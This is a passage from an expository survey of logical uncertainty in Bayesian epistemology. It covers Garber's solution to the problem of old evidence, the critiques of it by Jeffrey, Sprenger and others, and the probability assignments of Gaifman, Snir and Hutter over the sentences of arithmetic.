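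Pettigrew extends Lewis's argument to learning by thought. In his version, a person spreads weights over the cases she considers possible, drops the cases that her reasoning excludes, and scales up the rest. Suppose she knows that C means "A or B", and gives A a probability of 1/4, B one of 2/3 and C one of 3/4. These numbers fix the weights at 2/12 for the case in which A and B are both true, 1/12 for A alone, 6/12 for B alone and 3/12 for neither. When she works out that A and B can't both be true, she drops the first case and divides the other weights by 10/12, which gives 1/10 for A, 3/5 for B and 7/10 for C.

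Here her three probabilities determined the weights. If all eight cases had still been open, many sets of weights would have fitted those probabilities, and different sets could have led to different results. The physicist who learned that Maxwell's equations imply Fresnel's laws had the same difficulty.

### How much the weaker laws forbid

*Amplifying personal probability theory* (1967), a set of comments by the philosopher Abner Shimony, came from the session at which Savage spoke. In 1955 Shimony had defined strict coherence, a stricter standard than coherence that also rules out bets on which a person might lose and can at best break even. Hacking discussed this standard in a short note, *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence* (1968). Someone who is certain of a sentence should be willing to pay $1 for a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true, but this willingness violates strict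 coherence if the sentence is false in any possible case.

The effect of the stricter standard depends on which cases count as possible. If they are the logically possible cases, the odds on a digit of pi must still be 0 or 1, but if they are the personally possible cases, a person who hasn't computed the digit must not give odds of 0 or 1, because she would be staking money on something she hasn't established. Applied to personally possible cases, the standard would therefore rule out blind certainty about mathematics, but it would still permit odds of 0.9 or one in a million.

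Dogramaci has argued that a standard of this general kind may forbid nothing. He was criticizing a related theory by the philosopher Robbie Williams, who wanted to allow doubts even about elementary logic. Some philosophers respond to the paradox of "this sentence is false" by rejecting certain sentences of the form "P or not P". Williams thought a reasonable person could be unsure whether these philosophers were right, so he judged her probabilities against whatever might be true in her own view.

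Suppose someone gives rain a probability of 1/2, snow 1/2, and "rain or snow" 3/4. If she thinks it can't both rain and snow, she has broken the law of additivity. But we can always describe her as leaving a 1/4 chance that it will do both, which makes her probabilities consistent. Dogramaci argues that we should always prefer this description, since it has no downside and spares her a charge of irrationality. Likewise, a student who follows a correct proof and still doubts the conclusion escapes criticism because she thinks the conclusion might be false.

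Williams suggested in reply that the logic a person accepts could limit her possibilities, regardless of what she says might be true. He conceded that someone who accepts classical logic and the axioms of arithmetic would then have to be confident of Fermat's last theorem, even if she had never seen a proof.

Pettigrew defends his own version differently. He argues that even if for each logical truth there may be someone who can reasonably doubt it, it does not follow that any one person can reasonably doubt them all. He has derived the formula (p → q) → (not q → not p) many times while teaching logic, and so has ruled out every case in which it is false. If some lapse left him only 50% sure of it, he would violate the norm. This answers Dogramaci as long as there is a fact about which cases Pettigrew has ruled out, separate from his current probabilities. Pettigrew deliberately leaves open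 how ruling out works, so anyone who calls a particular person irrational still has to establish which cases that person has ruled out.

A person might also keep many cases open by never thinking. Hacking had already seen that Good's result on the value of evidence applies to thinking too, so she ought to think whenever she expects the improvement in her decisions to outweigh the effort. In Pettigrew's view, this explains why the same doubt can be unreasonable in a logic teacher and reasonable in a first-year student, who would need much more effort to remove it. It also gives him a limited defence of omniscience, because a being with unlimited speed and memory could reason without effort and so ought to know all of logic, though it might still need effort to make observations.

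The expected gain from thinking depends on the person's present probabilities, which may fit many different sets of weights. Pettigrew requires her to think only if thinking is worthwhile under every one of those sets. Someone who has ruled out very little has the most sets to consider, so the requirement is least likely to apply to people who have thought least.

### Impossible worlds and inconsistent choices

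The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka met the same problem in the logic of knowledge. In his theory, a person knows whatever is true in every world compatible with her knowledge, so she knows all the consequences of what she knows. In *Impossible Possible Worlds Vindicated* (1975), he added worlds containing contradictions that she could not easily detect, using a construction by Veikko Rantala. Rantala compared interpreting a sentence to drawing balls from an urn. "Everyone has a parent who has a sibling" takes three draws, one for each person it mentions. In an ordinary world the contents of the urn stay the same between draws, but in an impossible one they may change. A person who can follow only two draws will miss a change that shows up at the third. This theory limits ignorance more firmly than Hacking's approach does, since she must know everything she could find within the number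 of draws she can follow. But it allows for ignorance only about sentences with "every" and "some", so she would still have to recognise every tautology built from "and", "or" and "not", including the one with 300 letters.

The economist Barton Lipman began with choices, as Savage had. In Savage's theory, two logically equivalent descriptions of a bet describe the same act, so nobody can prefer one to the other. In *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (1999), Lipman allowed a person to rank them differently, and derived the states from that person's preferences. For example, Ruth might pay more for a ticket on "the digits of 8,751 add up to a multiple of 3" than for one on "8,751 is divisible by 3". Representing this preference as a choice under uncertainty requires a state in which the first ticket pays and the second does not. Such a state is impossible, but it explains what she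 does. This approach avoids having to ask what she has ruled out, but it takes her confusions as given, so it can describe her mistake without giving any reason to think she should correct it.

### Measuring incoherence

Another reply keeps the classical laws and measures how far a person departs from them. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, restated Savage's challenge as the problem of representing uncertainty so that one can learn from mere thinking or computing. They began with de Finetti's game, in which a person names a fair price for a quantity and must then buy or sell at that price. If the quantity is a digit of pi, paid in dollars, she might name $4.50, the average of the ten digits. If the digit is 7, a bookmaker buys from her at that price and makes $2.50 in every state, a sure loss she could have avoided only by naming $7.

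Seidenfeld and his colleagues distinguish two existing ways to avoid the problem. One is to relax the rule that a person who has probabilities for some sentences must also have them for all their logical combinations. The other draws on Good's "statistician's stooge", an imaginary assistant who withholds some information from the statistician. This lets her reason as if she did not have all the facts, which violates the principle that one should use all one's evidence.

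They propose instead the rate of incoherence, which compares a person's guaranteed loss with the size of her bets. Suppose we measure that size by the total stakes. The bettor who paid $1.02 for a guaranteed dollar lost 2 cents on stakes of $2, a rate of 1%. If she had given the sentence and its negation 0.6 each, the rate would have been 10%. Both sets of odds fail the classical test equally. For "the digit is a 7" at odds of 1/10, the rate is 90% if the digit is a 7 and 10% if it isn't. The method is therefore limited, because the person cannot find her own rate without computing the digit. She can reduce the inconsistencies she can see, but an observer who knows the answer may judge her very differently.

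### Omniscience as an ideal

Some philosophers accept that no human could be logically omniscient but still regard omniscience as an ideal. Dogramaci distinguishes two meanings of "ideal". The first is a simplification, like ignoring friction in a physics problem, which makes the theory easier but doesn't make its strange consequences true. In the second sense, an ideally rational person is one who never breaks any rule of rationality. David Christensen in 2004 and Declan Smithies in 2015 defended omniscience as an ideal in this second sense.

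One argument for their view starts with single steps of reasoning. It seems irrational to accept "p" and "if p then q" but not q. Every logical consequence in ordinary first-order logic can be reached by steps about as simple as this one, so a person who took every step she should would believe all of them. Christensen gives the example of a hiker named Kelly, who is confident that anyone near a grizzly cub is in danger and that she is near one, but not that she is in danger. Her friend Cherry has the same general belief about grizzlies but doesn't know that Kelly is near a cub. Both fail to conclude that Kelly is in danger, but only Kelly is irrational. Christensen thinks that correcting every failure like hers would eventually lead to omniscience.

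Dogramaci replies with the philosopher Gilbert Harman's idea that people should not clutter their minds with pointless conclusions. Someone who believes that birds fly may infer "birds fly or the moon is cheese", but has no duty to. A person has a duty to infer a conclusion only if she both is interested in it, or ought to be, and either can reach it by a simple step or recognises that it follows. Kelly ought to care about being in danger, but most people have no reason to care about most theorems.

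Dogramaci gives a similar answer to two other arguments. Christensen compared rationality with chess, where perfect play is the standard even though no human can achieve it. Dogramaci objects that a chess player has to move, whereas a thinker doesn't have to form an opinion. Smithies argued that everyone has justification for believing every logical truth, and that an ideal thinker believes whatever she has justification for. Dogramaci is willing to consider the first claim but rejects the second, since a justification may permit a belief without requiring it.

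Savage's example is a harder test for this defence. His bettor has to risk money on the digit, so she must take a view on it, and she has an interest in the answer. The digit does not follow from what she knows by a single simple step, and Dogramaci holds that a person cannot know a remote consequence without a proof. But each step of the calculation is simple, and she has an interest in taking it because it brings her closer to the digit. If that interest is enough to create a duty, she must keep taking steps until she has computed the digit. Savage's point was that the cost of computing should stop her, but the interest rule does not take that cost into account.

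Dogramaci's own proposal keeps Hacking's link to knowledge but bases its requirements on what a person is in a position to know, so that she can't escape a requirement by refusing to believe something obvious. He also adds rules for reasoning, because someone could satisfy the laws by accident or through a bizarre train of thought. For example, a detective who knows that either the butler or the maid, but not both, committed a murder should use that knowledge to make her probabilities for the two suspects add up to 1.

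Another of Hacking's rules applies when a person can know that p is not true unless q is, but gives q a lower probability than p. She must raise the probability of q or lower that of p until q is at least as probable as p. Like Good's axiom, the rule does not specify which to change. It also requires no change if she is already certain of q, even though a scientist who finds that her theory implies a well-established fact may have good reason to trust the theory more. In 1983 Daniel Garber used Hacking's idea to work on that case.

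## Learning that a theory implies a known fact: Glymour, Garber and their critics

The point at which Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts slowly from one orbit to the next, and nineteenth-century astronomers found that Newton's theory could not account for all of the shift. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity, his new theory of gravity, accounted for the remainder. Other physicists found this argument very strong. Bayesians hold that evidence confirms a theory if learning it raises the theory's probability. In *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, the philosopher Clark Glymour (1980) argued that on this account, Mercury's orbit could not have confirmed general relativity at all, because astronomers had already known about the shift for more than half a century.

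Let H be the theory and E the known fact. A physicist who is already certain of E gives it a probability of 1, and so also gives it a probability of 1 on the assumption that H is true. Bayes' theorem then yields

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E) = P(H) × 1 / 1 = P(H).

A little doubt about E barely changes the result. If H implies E and E has a probability of 0.99, learning E raises the probability of H from 0.3 to about 0.303.

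One natural reply is to use the probability the physicist would have given E if she had not known it. This works for a coin, since we can use the probability from before the toss. Glymour objected that there is no comparable moment in the case of Mercury's orbit. Urbain Le Verrier first calculated the unexplained shift in the middle of the nineteenth century, and around 1890 Simon Newcomb obtained a substantially larger value. Both had cut off an infinite series after its first terms without proving that it converged, so the whole anomaly might have been a mathematical mistake. In 1912 Eric Doolittle got almost the same value as Newcomb by a method that avoided this assumption. Astronomers' confidence therefore grew in stages, partly because they were resolving a logical uncertainty of their own, and no single stage provides the probability to use in Bayes' theorem.

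### What Einstein learned

Glymour also considered a different reply, which Daniel Garber had suggested to him before the book came out. Garber developed it in full in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983). He first separated two questions. One is why Mercury's orbit still counts as evidence for general relativity today, when it no longer raises anyone's confidence. He thought some version of the reply about counterfactual probabilities could answer this. The other is how the orbit raised Einstein's confidence in 1915. Garber answered that Einstein had learned something new, namely that his theory implied the known shift.

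This answer also explains why old evidence sometimes fails to confirm a theory. If a scientist designs a theory to imply a known fact, and knows from the start that it does, she learns nothing later from that implication, because her initial probability for the theory already takes the fact into account. A logically omniscient scientist is in this position with every theory, because she sees all its consequences as soon as she formulates it. Glymour's puzzle therefore arises from the assumption of omniscience. Philosophers had commonly accepted that assumption as a harmless simplification when explaining how people learn from experience. Garber concluded that they could not explain even that without also explaining how people learn logical truths.

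Garber found that Good's dynamic probability, the obvious candidate, failed when the evidence was already known. On his reading, a person who discovers that H implies E must raise P(E | H) to 1 and then restore coherence. If E is old evidence, P(E | H) is already 1, so the discovery changes nothing. If E is uncertain, the rule is too permissive, since it allows the probability of H to rise, fall or stay the same, as it did for the physicist comparing Maxwell's equations with Fresnel's laws.

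Garber wanted to treat learning an implication the way Bayesians treat learning any other fact, as a move from P(H) to P(H | "H implies E"). This requires "H implies E" to have a probability between 0 and 1 beforehand, which the classical laws forbid.

### Implication as a basic sentence

To let a Bayesian learn that a theory implies a known fact, Garber gave up trying to use a single language for all of science. He compared the Bayesian method to a hand-held calculator, into which a scientist enters only the sentences that matter for her problem. She knows that H is a theory of gravity with a complex mathematical structure, but the calculation leaves that structure out and treats H as a single unit.

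Garber then added "H implies E" as a third unit. The possible cases are the eight combinations of true and false for H, E and "H implies E". Since "H implies E" is false in some of them, a coherent person can give it any probability she likes. Like Hacking, Garber judged coherence against cases that logic may rule out, but he defined the cases by the chosen sentences rather than by what the person knows.

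So far nothing connects the third sentence with implication. Garber added a rule based on modus ponens, the inference from "A" and "if A then B" to "B":

P(H and E and "H implies E") = P(H and "H implies E").

This gives zero weight to the combination in which H is true, H implies E, and E is false. It has the sensible result that someone who is certain that H implies E must be certain of E on the assumption that H is true. It also requires her to reject H if she learns that H implies two claims that contradict each other by their truth-functional form.

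Garber proved that the rule does not require logical omniscience. He took a language with infinitely many basic sentences and added a sentence "A implies B" for every pair A and B of their combinations. He showed that some assignment of probabilities obeys the rule and gives every such implication a value strictly between 0 and 1, except that "A implies B" gets 0 when A is a tautology and B is a contradiction.

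### When the discovery raises the probability

A second theorem covers old evidence, where E is already certain. For any probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 for H and for "H implies E", there are infinitely many ways to fill in the remaining probabilities so that learning that H implies E raises the probability of H. The theorem excludes cases where H and E stand in some special logical relations.

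Garber's example gives H and "H implies E" a probability of 0.4 each. Since E is certain, only four combinations have nonzero probability. The first row below uses his numbers, and the other two use the same construction with different numbers.

| H true, implies E | H true, does not imply E | H false, implies E | H false, does not imply E | H after learning the implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
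| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Learning the implication rules out the second and fourth columns in each row. In the first row, the remaining columns have a total weight of 0.40, and those where H is true make up 0.30 of that total, so the probability of H rises from 0.4 to 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. It stays at 0.4 in the second row and falls to 0.25 in the third.

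The rows differ in how strongly the person connects H being true with H implying E. Learning that H implies E raises her probability for H exactly when she thinks the implication is more likely if H is true than if H is false. In the first row, these two probabilities are 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 and 0.10/0.60, or about 0.17. In the third, they are 0.25 and 0.5.

Learning that a theory implies a known fact can reasonably lower confidence in the theory. Jeffrey, writing in the same volume as Garber, imagined a theory of acupuncture that turns out to imply the correct value of the gravitational red shift, an effect of gravity on light. The discovery should make people trust the theory less, because acupuncture is unrelated to gravity and the likely explanation is that the theory contradicts itself and so implies everything.

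Garber admitted that he could not find an informative description of when a rise in probability is reasonable. His theorem shows that some probabilities have the desired effect, but not whether Einstein's did.

### Newton and the tides

Jeffrey tried to supply the missing conditions, with help from the philosophers David Lewis, John Etchemendy and Calvin Normore. He supposed that Newton, when formulating his theory of gravity, expected it to explain the tides but did not yet know the detailed facts about them. Newton could still hope that the theory implied the truth about the tides, whatever that was.

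Let S be the claim that H implies something about the tides, and T the claim that H implies the truth about them. According to Jeffrey's theorem, learning T raises the probability of H if Newton is not sure beforehand that H implies nothing false about the tides, and if learning S does not make him more doubtful of H.

The proof starts from the fact that a true theory has only true consequences. If H is true and implies something about the tides, it therefore implies the truth about them, so P(H and T) = P(H and S). P(H and S) is at least P(H) × P(S) by the second condition, and P(S) is greater than P(T) by the first. So P(H and T) is greater than P(H) × P(T), which means that P(H | T) is greater than P(H). Suppose, for example, that P(H) is 0.3, P(S) is 0.8 and P(T) is 0.5, and that H and S are independent. Then P(H and T) is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and learning T raises the probability of H from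 0.3 to 0.24/0.5 = 0.48.

The theorem depends heavily on its second condition, which Sprenger criticises on two grounds in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* (2014). The first comes from John Earman's 1992 work. Suppose that E is certain, and that H seemed equally likely to imply E or its negation. Half the probability that H implies one or the other then falls on the case where H implies the negation of E, and so is false. To make up for this, learning that H implies E must at least double the probability of H. The condition therefore cannot hold for any theory whose probability is already above one half, though it is hard to see why old evidence should be unable to confirm a probable theory.

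Sprenger's other objection concerns Newton's reason for liking a theory that had implications for the tides. Being testable makes such a theory worth pursuing but not more likely to be true, and Karl Popper argued that a theory which rules out more possibilities is less probable, since it can be wrong in more ways. The objection seems right as a warning against treating Jeffrey's condition as a general law. It has less force in particular cases, because Jeffrey asks only that learning S should not lower the probability of H, and a scientist who understands the theory well may have good reason to think that it would not.

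### Is it really implication?

A more basic weakness of Garber's system is that its added sentences have little to do with implication. As he noted, his rule still holds if "A implies B" is read as "A and B are both true", in which case learning the sentence would make A certain. In his proof that implications can have intermediate probabilities, he in effect reads "A implies B" as "not A" in the ordinary case, so learning it would reduce A's probability to 0. Both readings satisfy the rule, yet they give opposite answers to the question the system was meant to settle.

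One could tighten the connection with further rules, and Garber listed several that his own does not entail. Under his rule, for example, a person can be certain that A implies B and that B implies C, and still doubt that A implies C. But each additional rule removes some freedom and brings the person closer to omniscience. One tempting rule, that anyone certain of "either A is false or B is true" must be certain that A implies B, would undo the whole solution. Someone certain of E is also certain of "either H is false or E is true" for every H, so she would have to be certain that every theory implies E and could never discover that one did.

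The reasoner in Garber's system is also still omniscient about truth-functional logic, including the tautology with 300 letters. Suppose A implies B purely through the arrangement of "and", "or" and "not". She must be certain that either A is false or B is true, but she may doubt the separate sentence "A implies B". Garber defended this by arguing that knowing a sentence to be true differs from knowing that logic guarantees it. He added that scientists mostly care about richer kinds of implication, which the calculator does not analyse. That defence works for Einstein, who had trouble solving equations, but not for someone struggling with a large truth table.

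Glymour objected for a different reason. He agreed that scientists learn a connection between theory and evidence, but thought that philosophers should study the connection itself, and that changes in degree of belief were at best a by-product. In his own account, called bootstrapping, scientists test a hypothesis by using other parts of a theory to calculate values from the data, then checking whether these values fit the hypothesis.

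Garber replied that such connections are too easy to find. Given an equation from physics and figures from a sociological survey, one can nearly always invent an auxiliary hypothesis that converts those figures into values that satisfy the equation, and would have converted any other figures into values that violate it. By Glymour's definition, the survey then confirms the equation relative to that hypothesis. Nobody would take this seriously, and Garber argued that probabilities can express why, since discovering this connection need not raise anyone's confidence in the equation, whereas discovering the connection with Mercury's orbit did raise Einstein's confidence in his theory. The reply shows that an account of evidence needs some measure of how much a connection matters. But Garber's system records the difference without explaining it, so Glymour's question about which connections ought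 to matter remains.

### Later repairs

Sprenger's own solution combines Garber's idea with the counterfactual probabilities that Glymour distrusted. He uses the probabilities of an imagined scientist who understands the theory well but reasons imperfectly and does not know the full record of observations. For her, E is still uncertain. She must meet three conditions:

1. If H is true and implies E, then E is certain.
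2. If H is false, learning whether it implies E makes no difference to E, which keeps some positive probability.
3. If H is true but does not imply E, then E has a probability below a certain limit. When H and "H implies E" are independent, that limit is 1.

Sprenger motivates the second condition with an example. Steven has had to cancel a ski trip, and he mentions that if he were going, he would buy a new winter jacket. Since he isn't going, his friends learn nothing from this about whether he will buy one.

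Under these conditions, learning both E and that H implies E raises the probability of H more than learning E alone. Suppose H has a probability of 0.3 and, whether or not it is true, an even chance of implying E. Let E have a probability of 0.4 if H is true without implying it, and 0.2 if H is false. Learning E alone raises the probability of H from 0.3 to 0.6, and learning the implication as well raises it to about 0.68. A second theorem allows E to be slightly less than certain in the first condition, so the theorem also covers explanations weaker than strict deduction.

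This version does not need Jeffrey's disputed condition, but it requires choosing the imagined scientist's probabilities. Sprenger considers such judgments routine in science, as when a statistician says how probable some data would be if a hypothesis were true. They are routine for a coin with a stated bias, but making them for Mercury's orbit in 1915 still requires answering Glymour's question of how much of the record to remove.

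Hartmann and Fitelson (2015), in *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, also relaxed the standard assumptions. They replaced "H implies E" with the weaker claim that H adequately explains E, which suits much of science better because a theory may explain a fact without entailing it. Kinney (2017), in *Inductive Explanation and Garber-Style Solutions to the Problem of Old Evidence*, argues that in such cases both this solution and Sprenger's are either unsound or poorly motivated, depending on the kind of explanation. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, rejects the whole approach and maintains that a classical Bayesian can solve the problem. In the 1980s he had proposed measuring E's support for a theory by how much a person's odds on the theory would change if she were only now learning E.

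### Where the numbers come from

The debate's main contribution to the study of logical uncertainty is Garber's demonstration that a person can doubt an implication, still obey the laws of probability over a suitable set of sentences, and then learn the implication by the ordinary Bayesian rule. Unlike Good's amended axiom, this rule gives a unique result, but only because the person has already stated how probable the implication is and how it bears on the theory. She still has the freedom that Good allowed, but she uses it when she chooses her initial probabilities instead of when she discovers the implication.

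The example of the digit of pi shows how large this freedom is. Suppose someone is certain of the axioms of arithmetic. She enters ten sentences into Garber's calculator, each claiming that the axioms imply a particular value for the digit, along with the fact that the digit has only one value. Since she is certain of the axioms, Garber's rule doesn't allow an implied value to be false, so her probabilities for the ten implications can't add up to more than 1. But a probability of 0.9 for a 7 is still as acceptable as 1/10, as it was under Good's and Hacking's rules. What she knows about pi could guide her choice, but Garber's calculator receives only the probabilities she chooses.

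## Probabilities for the sentences of mathematics, from Gaifman to Hutter

Garber's calculator holds only the sentences that a scientist enters. Logicians had meanwhile worked on the larger problem of giving a probability to every sentence of a formal language at once, including sentences about "every number" or "some number". Rudolf Carnap, whose system Good thought a reasoning machine would need, had begun this work with a very small language. In *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, Gaifman and Snir (1982) describe it as having names for objects, a few predicates such as "is red", and no words for "every" or "some". Carnap also required the probabilities to stay the same when the names of objects were swapped, which Gaifman and Snir considered extremely restrictive.

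The Polish logician Jerzy Łoś published an axiomatic treatment of probability in 1955. In 1964 the Israeli logician and philosopher Haim Gaifman assigned probabilities to the sentences of full first-order languages, which can express "every" and "some", and dropped Carnap's symmetry. Gaifman and Snir credit Gaifman with this idea and describe a proposal by Łoś as a later variant. In 1966 Dana Scott and Peter Krauss extended Gaifman's theory to languages with infinitely long sentences.

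### Sentences and models

A model of some axioms is a structure in which all of them are true. Every sentence of the language is either true or false in a given model. The intended model of Peano arithmetic consists of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but the axioms have other models too. We can show this by adding a new name, c, and the infinitely many axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. The ordinary numbers satisfy any finite selection of these axioms if c names a large enough number. By the compactness theorem, a set of sentences has a model if every finite part of it has one. So Peano arithmetic has a model that contains an element larger than every ordinary number. Logicians call such elements nonstandard.

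One way to get coherent probabilities is to spread a total weight of 1 over the models of some axioms and take the probability of a sentence to be the total weight of the models in which it is true. A sentence that follows from the axioms is true in all the models, so its probability is 1. Two sentences that exclude each other are never true in the same model, so the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

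The main theorem of the subject is the converse. Every coherent assignment of probabilities to sentences comes from exactly one way of spreading weight over models, which mathematicians call a probability measure. *The two update problem part 1*, a post on the Alignment Forum, credits Paul Christiano with a proof for a short version of the laws. Tautologies get 1, contradictions get 0, and the probability of A always equals that of "A and B" plus that of "A and not B". Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, prove the theorem for higher-order logic, in which sentences can also generalise about functions and properties. Their proof has these steps:

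1. Each sentence picks out the set of models in which it is true. Give that set the probability of the sentence. Two sentences that pick out the same set are equivalent, so coherence has already given them the same number.
2. Additivity for sentences makes the numbers add up correctly for any finite collection of these sets.
3. A measure must also behave well in infinite cases. If a sequence of sets keeps shrinking and no model belongs to all of them, their probabilities must fall to 0. By compactness, if every set in the sequence contained a model, some model would belong to all of them. So one of the sets is already empty, and its probability is 0.
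4. A standard theorem of measure theory, due to Constantin Carathéodory, then extends the numbers in exactly one way to all the other sets that one can build from these.

We count models that make the same sentences true as one here, so we can also think of the weight as spread over the completions of the axioms. A completion is a consistent extension of the axioms that settles every sentence of the language as true or false.

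Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor refute the sentence expressing its own consistency, assuming, as before, that its axioms prove only truths. Kurt Gödel had also shown that any sentence true in every model of some axioms has a proof from them, so the consistency sentence must be true in some models of Peano arithmetic and false in others. In the models where it is false, a nonstandard element satisfies the formal definition of a code number for a proof of a contradiction, although no ordinary number does. Someone who puts a weight of 0.3 on models where the sentence is true and 0.7 on models where it is false gives consistency a probability of 0.3, and any other split is just as coherent.

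The axioms settle the 87,653rd digit of pi, so the digit is the same in every model, and moving weight between models doesn't change the probability of any value. To be unsure of the digit, a person would have to put weight on cases that contradict the axioms, as Hacking's personally possible cases can.

### The Gaifman condition

In his 1964 paper, Gaifman also required the probability that every number has a property F to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n numbers all have it. Scott and Krauss later named this requirement after him.

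Coherence guarantees only half of this condition. "Every number has F" implies "the first n numbers have F", so the probability of the first sentence can't exceed that of the second for any n, and therefore can't exceed the limit as n grows. It can be lower than the limit, because a model can contain a nonstandard element that lacks F even when every ordinary number has it. The difference equals the total probability assigned to such models.

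A machine tosses a coin forever. Someone gives a probability of 0.1 to "every toss lands heads" and otherwise thinks the coin is fair. For her, the probability that the first n tosses all land heads is 0.1 + 0.9/2ⁿ, which falls towards 0.1 as n grows, so she meets the condition. If the first five tosses land heads, her probability for "every toss lands heads" rises to 0.78, and after ten heads it is 0.99.

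Now suppose she moves 0.04 of her 0.1 to models in which every toss with an ordinary number lands heads, but some toss with a nonstandard number lands tails. After n heads in a row, her probability for "every toss lands heads" is 0.06/(0.1 + 0.9/2ⁿ), which rises towards 0.6 but never passes it. No observation can remove the remaining doubt, because every toss that anyone can observe has an ordinary number.

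### Non-dogmatism and its conflict with the Gaifman condition

Meeting the Gaifman condition isn't enough for learning. If a reasoner gives "every toss lands heads" a probability of 0, a million heads in a row will leave it at 0, because Bayes' theorem updates a probability by multiplying it. Non-dogmatism requires that no sentence get probability 0 unless the axioms refute it, or 1 unless they prove it. Hutter and colleagues connect this requirement with a principle of the nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, that an event of probability 0, singled out in advance, will not happen. Anything that could happen therefore needs a positive probability.

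They also prove how the two demands combine. Since "all numbers have F" implies "the first n have F", the probability of the first given the second is

P(all have F | first n have F) = P(all have F) / P(first n have F).

This ratio rises to 1 exactly when P(all have F) is positive and the denominator falls to that value. A reasoner can therefore become sure of a general law by checking instances only if the law's starting probability is positive and the Gaifman condition holds for it.

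In arithmetic she can't have both in full. Consistency amounts to the claim that no number is the code of a proof of a contradiction. A finite calculation can check this for any particular number, and the check always succeeds if arithmetic is consistent. Each instance is therefore provable and gets probability 1, as does the claim about the first n numbers, for every n.

| Condition | What it permits for "Peano arithmetic is consistent" |
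|---|---|
| Coherence | Any probability from 0 to 1 |
| Non-dogmatism | Anything strictly between 0 and 1 |
| Gaifman condition | Exactly 1 |

A coherent reasoner who meets the Gaifman condition for the ordinary numbers is certain of every truth of arithmetic, not only of consistency. Such a reasoner gives probability 1 to a true claim about all numbers if it gives probability 1 to each instance, and to a true claim that some number has a property if it gives probability 1 to one instance. We can reach every true sentence of arithmetic this way by starting from simple calculations and adding one "every" or "some" at a time. The reasoner is therefore certain even of truths that nobody can prove from the axioms, whereas logical omniscience covers only the provable ones.

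### Certain mathematics and an uncertain world

Gaifman and Snir accepted this consequence and used probability only for uncertainty about empirical facts. Their language contains arithmetic and some empirical terms, such as a predicate H, where H(13) means that the thirteenth toss lands heads. Every world in their theory has the same natural numbers and the same mathematics, but the empirical facts differ. A sentence of pure arithmetic therefore gets probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

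No program could compute these probabilities for all sentences. The true sentences of arithmetic are those with probability 1, so such a program would give a formula of arithmetic that defines arithmetical truth, and Alfred Tarski had proved that no such formula exists. However, the values for simple empirical sentences, those without "every" or "some", determine all the others. For a coin that lands heads with probability p, a particular sequence of k heads and l tails has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ˡ, which is easy to compute. Gaifman and Snir therefore measured the complexity of a prior, a person's probabilities before any evidence, by how hard it is to define its values on these simple sentences.

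They proved two theorems about learning. In both, a person runs a series of tests, and any two worlds differ on at least one of them. According to the first theorem, her probability for any hypothesis in the language tends to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false, except perhaps in a set of worlds to which she gave total probability 0. The hypotheses can be elaborate, such as the claim that some computer program of a given type produces the whole sequence of tosses.

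The second theorem concerns two people who start with different priors but give probability 0 to the same sets of worlds. As the evidence grows, their probabilities approach each other for all sentences together, again except in a set of worlds to which they gave probability 0. After ten heads, the person who gave "every toss lands heads" a probability of 0.1 is at 0.991, and someone who started at 0.5 is at 0.999. Someone who started at 0 stays at 0 however many heads come up.

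Gaifman and Snir compared these theorems to the law of large numbers and called them "inner answers" to the question of whether evidence leads to the truth. The first theorem shows that a person should expect, given her own prior, to find the truth, but it guarantees nothing if that prior gave no weight to the actual world. The second theorem shows agreement only among people who had already ruled out the same possibilities.

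Priors should therefore rule out as little as possible, but ruling out less requires a more complex prior. If a program computes a prior's values for simple sentences about coin tosses as exact fractions, we can use it to generate a sequence of tosses, choosing at each step whichever outcome has the lower probability under the prior, given the tosses so far. The prior gives the first n terms a probability of at most 1/2ⁿ, so it gives the whole sequence a probability of 0. But because a program generates the sequence, the language has a consistent sentence stating that the tosses follow it, and the prior is dogmatic about that sentence. Gaifman and Snir proved more generally that a prior must become more complex to give positive probability to wider classes of consistent sentences, and that for any definable prior there is a more complex one that is less dogmatic.

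### The prior of Hutter and his colleagues

In a 2013 journal paper, Hutter and colleagues asked how to extend probabilities given for some sentences to all the others. The answer should agree with ordinary deduction when the given probabilities are all 0 or 1, and let a reasoner learn general laws from instances.

Full non-dogmatism conflicts with the Gaifman condition, so Hutter and his colleagues required only that every sentence true in at least one separating model get a positive probability. Roughly, a model is separating if every general claim that is false in it fails for an object that the language can name. A model is not separating if the only counterexamples to such a claim are nonstandard elements. The negation of the consistency sentence is true only in models that are not separating, so it may get probability 0.

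With a countable vocabulary, a coherent prior can meet both the Gaifman condition and the weaker demand. One can build such a prior by listing all the sentences that have separating models, picking one such model for each, and giving the first model a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. All the weight is then on separating models, which is equivalent to the Gaifman condition, and the sentence in place k on the list has a probability of at least 1/2ᵏ. Hutter and colleagues prove that the priors meeting both conditions are exactly those that can confirm every general law with a separating model.

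They handle given probabilities by minimum relative entropy, which chooses the probabilities that fit the given ones and otherwise stay as close as possible to the prior. Suppose the prior gives 1/4 to each of the four combinations of A and B, and the probability of "A or B" is then set to 0.9. The rule raises the three combinations that make "A or B" true to 0.3 each and lowers the fourth to 0.1, so the probability of A rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The rule gives a single probability where Good's black box would often give only limits, but that probability depends on the prior.

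For arithmetic, this prior is even further from being computable than a merely coherent one. A program that listed the sentences with separating models would be deciding which sentences of arithmetic are true. The paper ends by briefly discussing how automated reasoners might approximate the theory, but it does not cover what such a reasoner should believe about a digit of pi while the approximation is still running.

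### What a program can approximate

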